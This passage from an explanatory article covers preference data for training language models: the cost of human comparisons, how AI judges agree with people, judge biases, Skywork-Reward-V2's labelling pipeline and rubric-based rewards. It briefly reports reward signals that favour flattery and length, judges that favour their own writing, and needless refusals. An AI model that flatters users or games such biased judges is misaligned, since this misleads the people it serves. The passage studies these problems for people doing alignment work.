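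The method did make the standard easier to change. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help and required no new human labels. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people haven't observed closely.

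### What human comparisons cost

In Lambert's example, a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and takes six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, which arrive while both sides are still working out what they want. Buyers also have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

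The default terms often bar the buyer from releasing the results openly. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public releases.

A small team can collect comparisons more cheaply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all. Some annotators were unpaid co-authors, so the real cost was probably higher.

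AI judges cost far less than human ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paid about $0.001 per comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4, with each model judging every pair twice. A million comparisons would cost $1,000 or $15,000 at those prices, and $100,000 to $700,000 at Liu and colleagues' rates. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, says model-made data is also much faster to collect, but that it worked only once models reached the level of GPT-4. Constitutional AI is at least a partial exception, since it came out a few months before GPT-4.

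### Agreement with people

On fairly easy pairs, AI judges can agree with people as often as people agree with each other. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese responses. On average, two people agreed 78% of the time, a person and a model 83%, and two models 93%. The responses came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many of the choices were probably easy.

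The models may agree with each other so often because they are more accurate than the students, or because they make the same mistakes. As a rough test, the earlier formula for independent errors implies that the students were right 88% of the time and the models 96%, so a student and a model should agree 85% of the time. They actually agreed 83% of the time, so the models may share some mistakes, but a difference this small could be chance, and the formula ignores the ties that students could record.

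Model judges do worse on close pairs. When Lv and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between two strong research reports, it matched the majority of three experts only 60% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which the researchers treat as a practical ceiling for any model. That ceiling is too low, because a majority vote is more reliable than one expert. If experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert would match the majority about 78% of the time, so GPT-5 was far from replacing an expert.

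A judge's consistency is also a poor guide to its quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores.

### What AI judges favour

Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the table, 1 means the judge always chose the response with the feature, −1 means it always chose the other response, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

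| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

People also prefer formatted responses, but less strongly than most model judges do. On 30 of these pairs, two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If all the remaining choices went to the plain version, a reward model would learn a reward gap between the two versions of 0.28 from the annotators' choices and 0.99 to 3.48 from those judges' choices.

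Soumik found almost no position bias, which is a preference for whichever response comes first or second. However, the test used two identical responses, for which a tie is the obvious answer. A judge could still lean toward the first of two responses that differ slightly. The usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders. Soumik combined this with step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts differed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the highest in the study. (Ties counted as a third possible answer, so these figures aren't comparable with agreement rates for two-way choices.)

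Judges also tend to favour their own writing. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge, so using a judge from a different model family may not remove the bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found further differences among four judges, and only one of the judges had no length bias. Two judges can match people's choices equally often and still have different biases, so a developer has to measure bias separately from agreement.

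Lambert's book, as summarized by its publisher, Manning, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Human data is still biased, since annotators have often rewarded length and flattery. But its extra noise, unlike bias, mostly averages out in a large dataset.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues combined human and AI labels in a project that gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to their starting data did not improve the reward model. A reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons agreed with Chatbot Arena's users 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Anthropic had found something similar in 2022.

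The first stage had eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good response needed. This gave annotators a short guideline for every pair.
2. Annotators checked a small share of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult AI models, but they made the final decision.
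3. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs. They retrieved fewer when it was right, down to one when it was 90% confident.
5. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The second stage used no human annotators. The researchers kept existing labels that matched their best reward model's predictions and sent the others to the AI judges. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, provided another check. About 26 million comparisons remained.

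The best reward model trained on this data had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

In experiments on the first round, filtering additional pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who worked in the traditional way, seeing only the conversation and the two responses, raised the score by 0.4 points, little more than AI judges did. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had the AI-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they had search and AI tools as well, so most of the benefit came from people who could look things up.

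The researchers also relabelled their human-checked pairs by different methods and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who used AI tools, so the comparison favours the mixed methods. The poor result for AI judges alone may be out of date, because the researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale, and models have improved a lot since. Their method also provides little evidence about contested questions, because they discarded pairs when annotators couldn't decide between the responses. They acknowledge that fixed guidelines for each pair may miss minority preferences.

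### Criteria for each prompt

A developer can also list what a good response needs and have a judge check one item at a time. The rule-based rewards described earlier used a list for each type of request, and newer methods use one for each prompt. For the wine-stained jumper, the criteria might be "doesn't recommend mixing dangerous chemicals" (with a weight of 3), "recommends cold water" (2) and "explains how to dry wool" (1).

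Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used GPT-5 to write weighted criteria before the policy produced any responses. A judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and also gives the response an overall score. Short programs check exact requirements such as a word limit. The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

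where $s_r$ is the weighted average over the criteria, $s_c$ is the share of program checks passed, $s_g$ is the overall score (all from 0 to 1), and $\alpha$ is the weight on the overall score. A response that meets the first two criteria and partly meets the third has an $s_r$ of 0.92. If its overall score is 0.8 but it breaks the user's word limit, the reward with $\alpha$ at 1 is 0.57. If the user hadn't set a limit, $s_c$ would drop out and the reward would be 0.86.

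The method needed no new human comparisons. It raised one judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 that Skywork-Reward-V2 scored without the reversed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 still scored higher on the benchmark's safety questions, 96.7 to 92.2. Policies trained with the new reward gained 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five other benchmarks.

A model may write sensible criteria that miss what people care about. In tests by Lv and colleagues, scoring reports with GPT-5's criteria matched the experts' preference 60.8% of the time, hardly more often than GPT-5 did without criteria. General criteria written by people matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Lv and colleagues then trained a smaller model to write criteria, rewarding it when its criteria gave the experts' preferred report the higher score. The trained model's criteria matched the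 experts' preference 65.7% of the time. A research system trained with these criteria scored 49.3 on a benchmark with AI judges, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's criteria. This is a good use of human comparisons, because about 4,500 were enough to train a model that can write criteria for new questions.

Some responses can be compared without a human or model judge. In mathematics, a program can mark a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert describes a similar method for precise instructions. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then generates a second poem without that condition. The first becomes the preferred response to the full request. Harm is rarely this easy to check, since no simple program can determine whether a chemistry explanation would help a poisoner.

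### What people still supply

It isn't publicly known how much the leading developers still rely on human comparisons. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Weng and colleagues cite recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that developers use criteria, AI judges and programs in large-scale training, but this doesn't show how many human comparisons they still use. The withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that human judgments still mattered in 2025.

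According to Lambert, buyers of human data now also spend heavily on prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Liu and colleagues found that for mathematics and code, AI models were more efficient and reliable than their human annotators, who often weren't experts in those subjects. People are harder to replace when the question is what they want or which of two risks they would rather accept.

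Human comparisons are also needed to audit the judges, which takes far fewer labels than training does. In Soumik's tests, 400 human-labelled pairs were enough to estimate a judge's agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points. At Liu and colleagues' rates, those labels would cost $40 to $280, though experts would charge more. A developer training a model to avoid harm should include pairs that reveal particular mistakes by the judge, such as a needless refusal beside a helpful answer, or a polite, well-formatted response that assists a crime beside a blunt one that doesn't.
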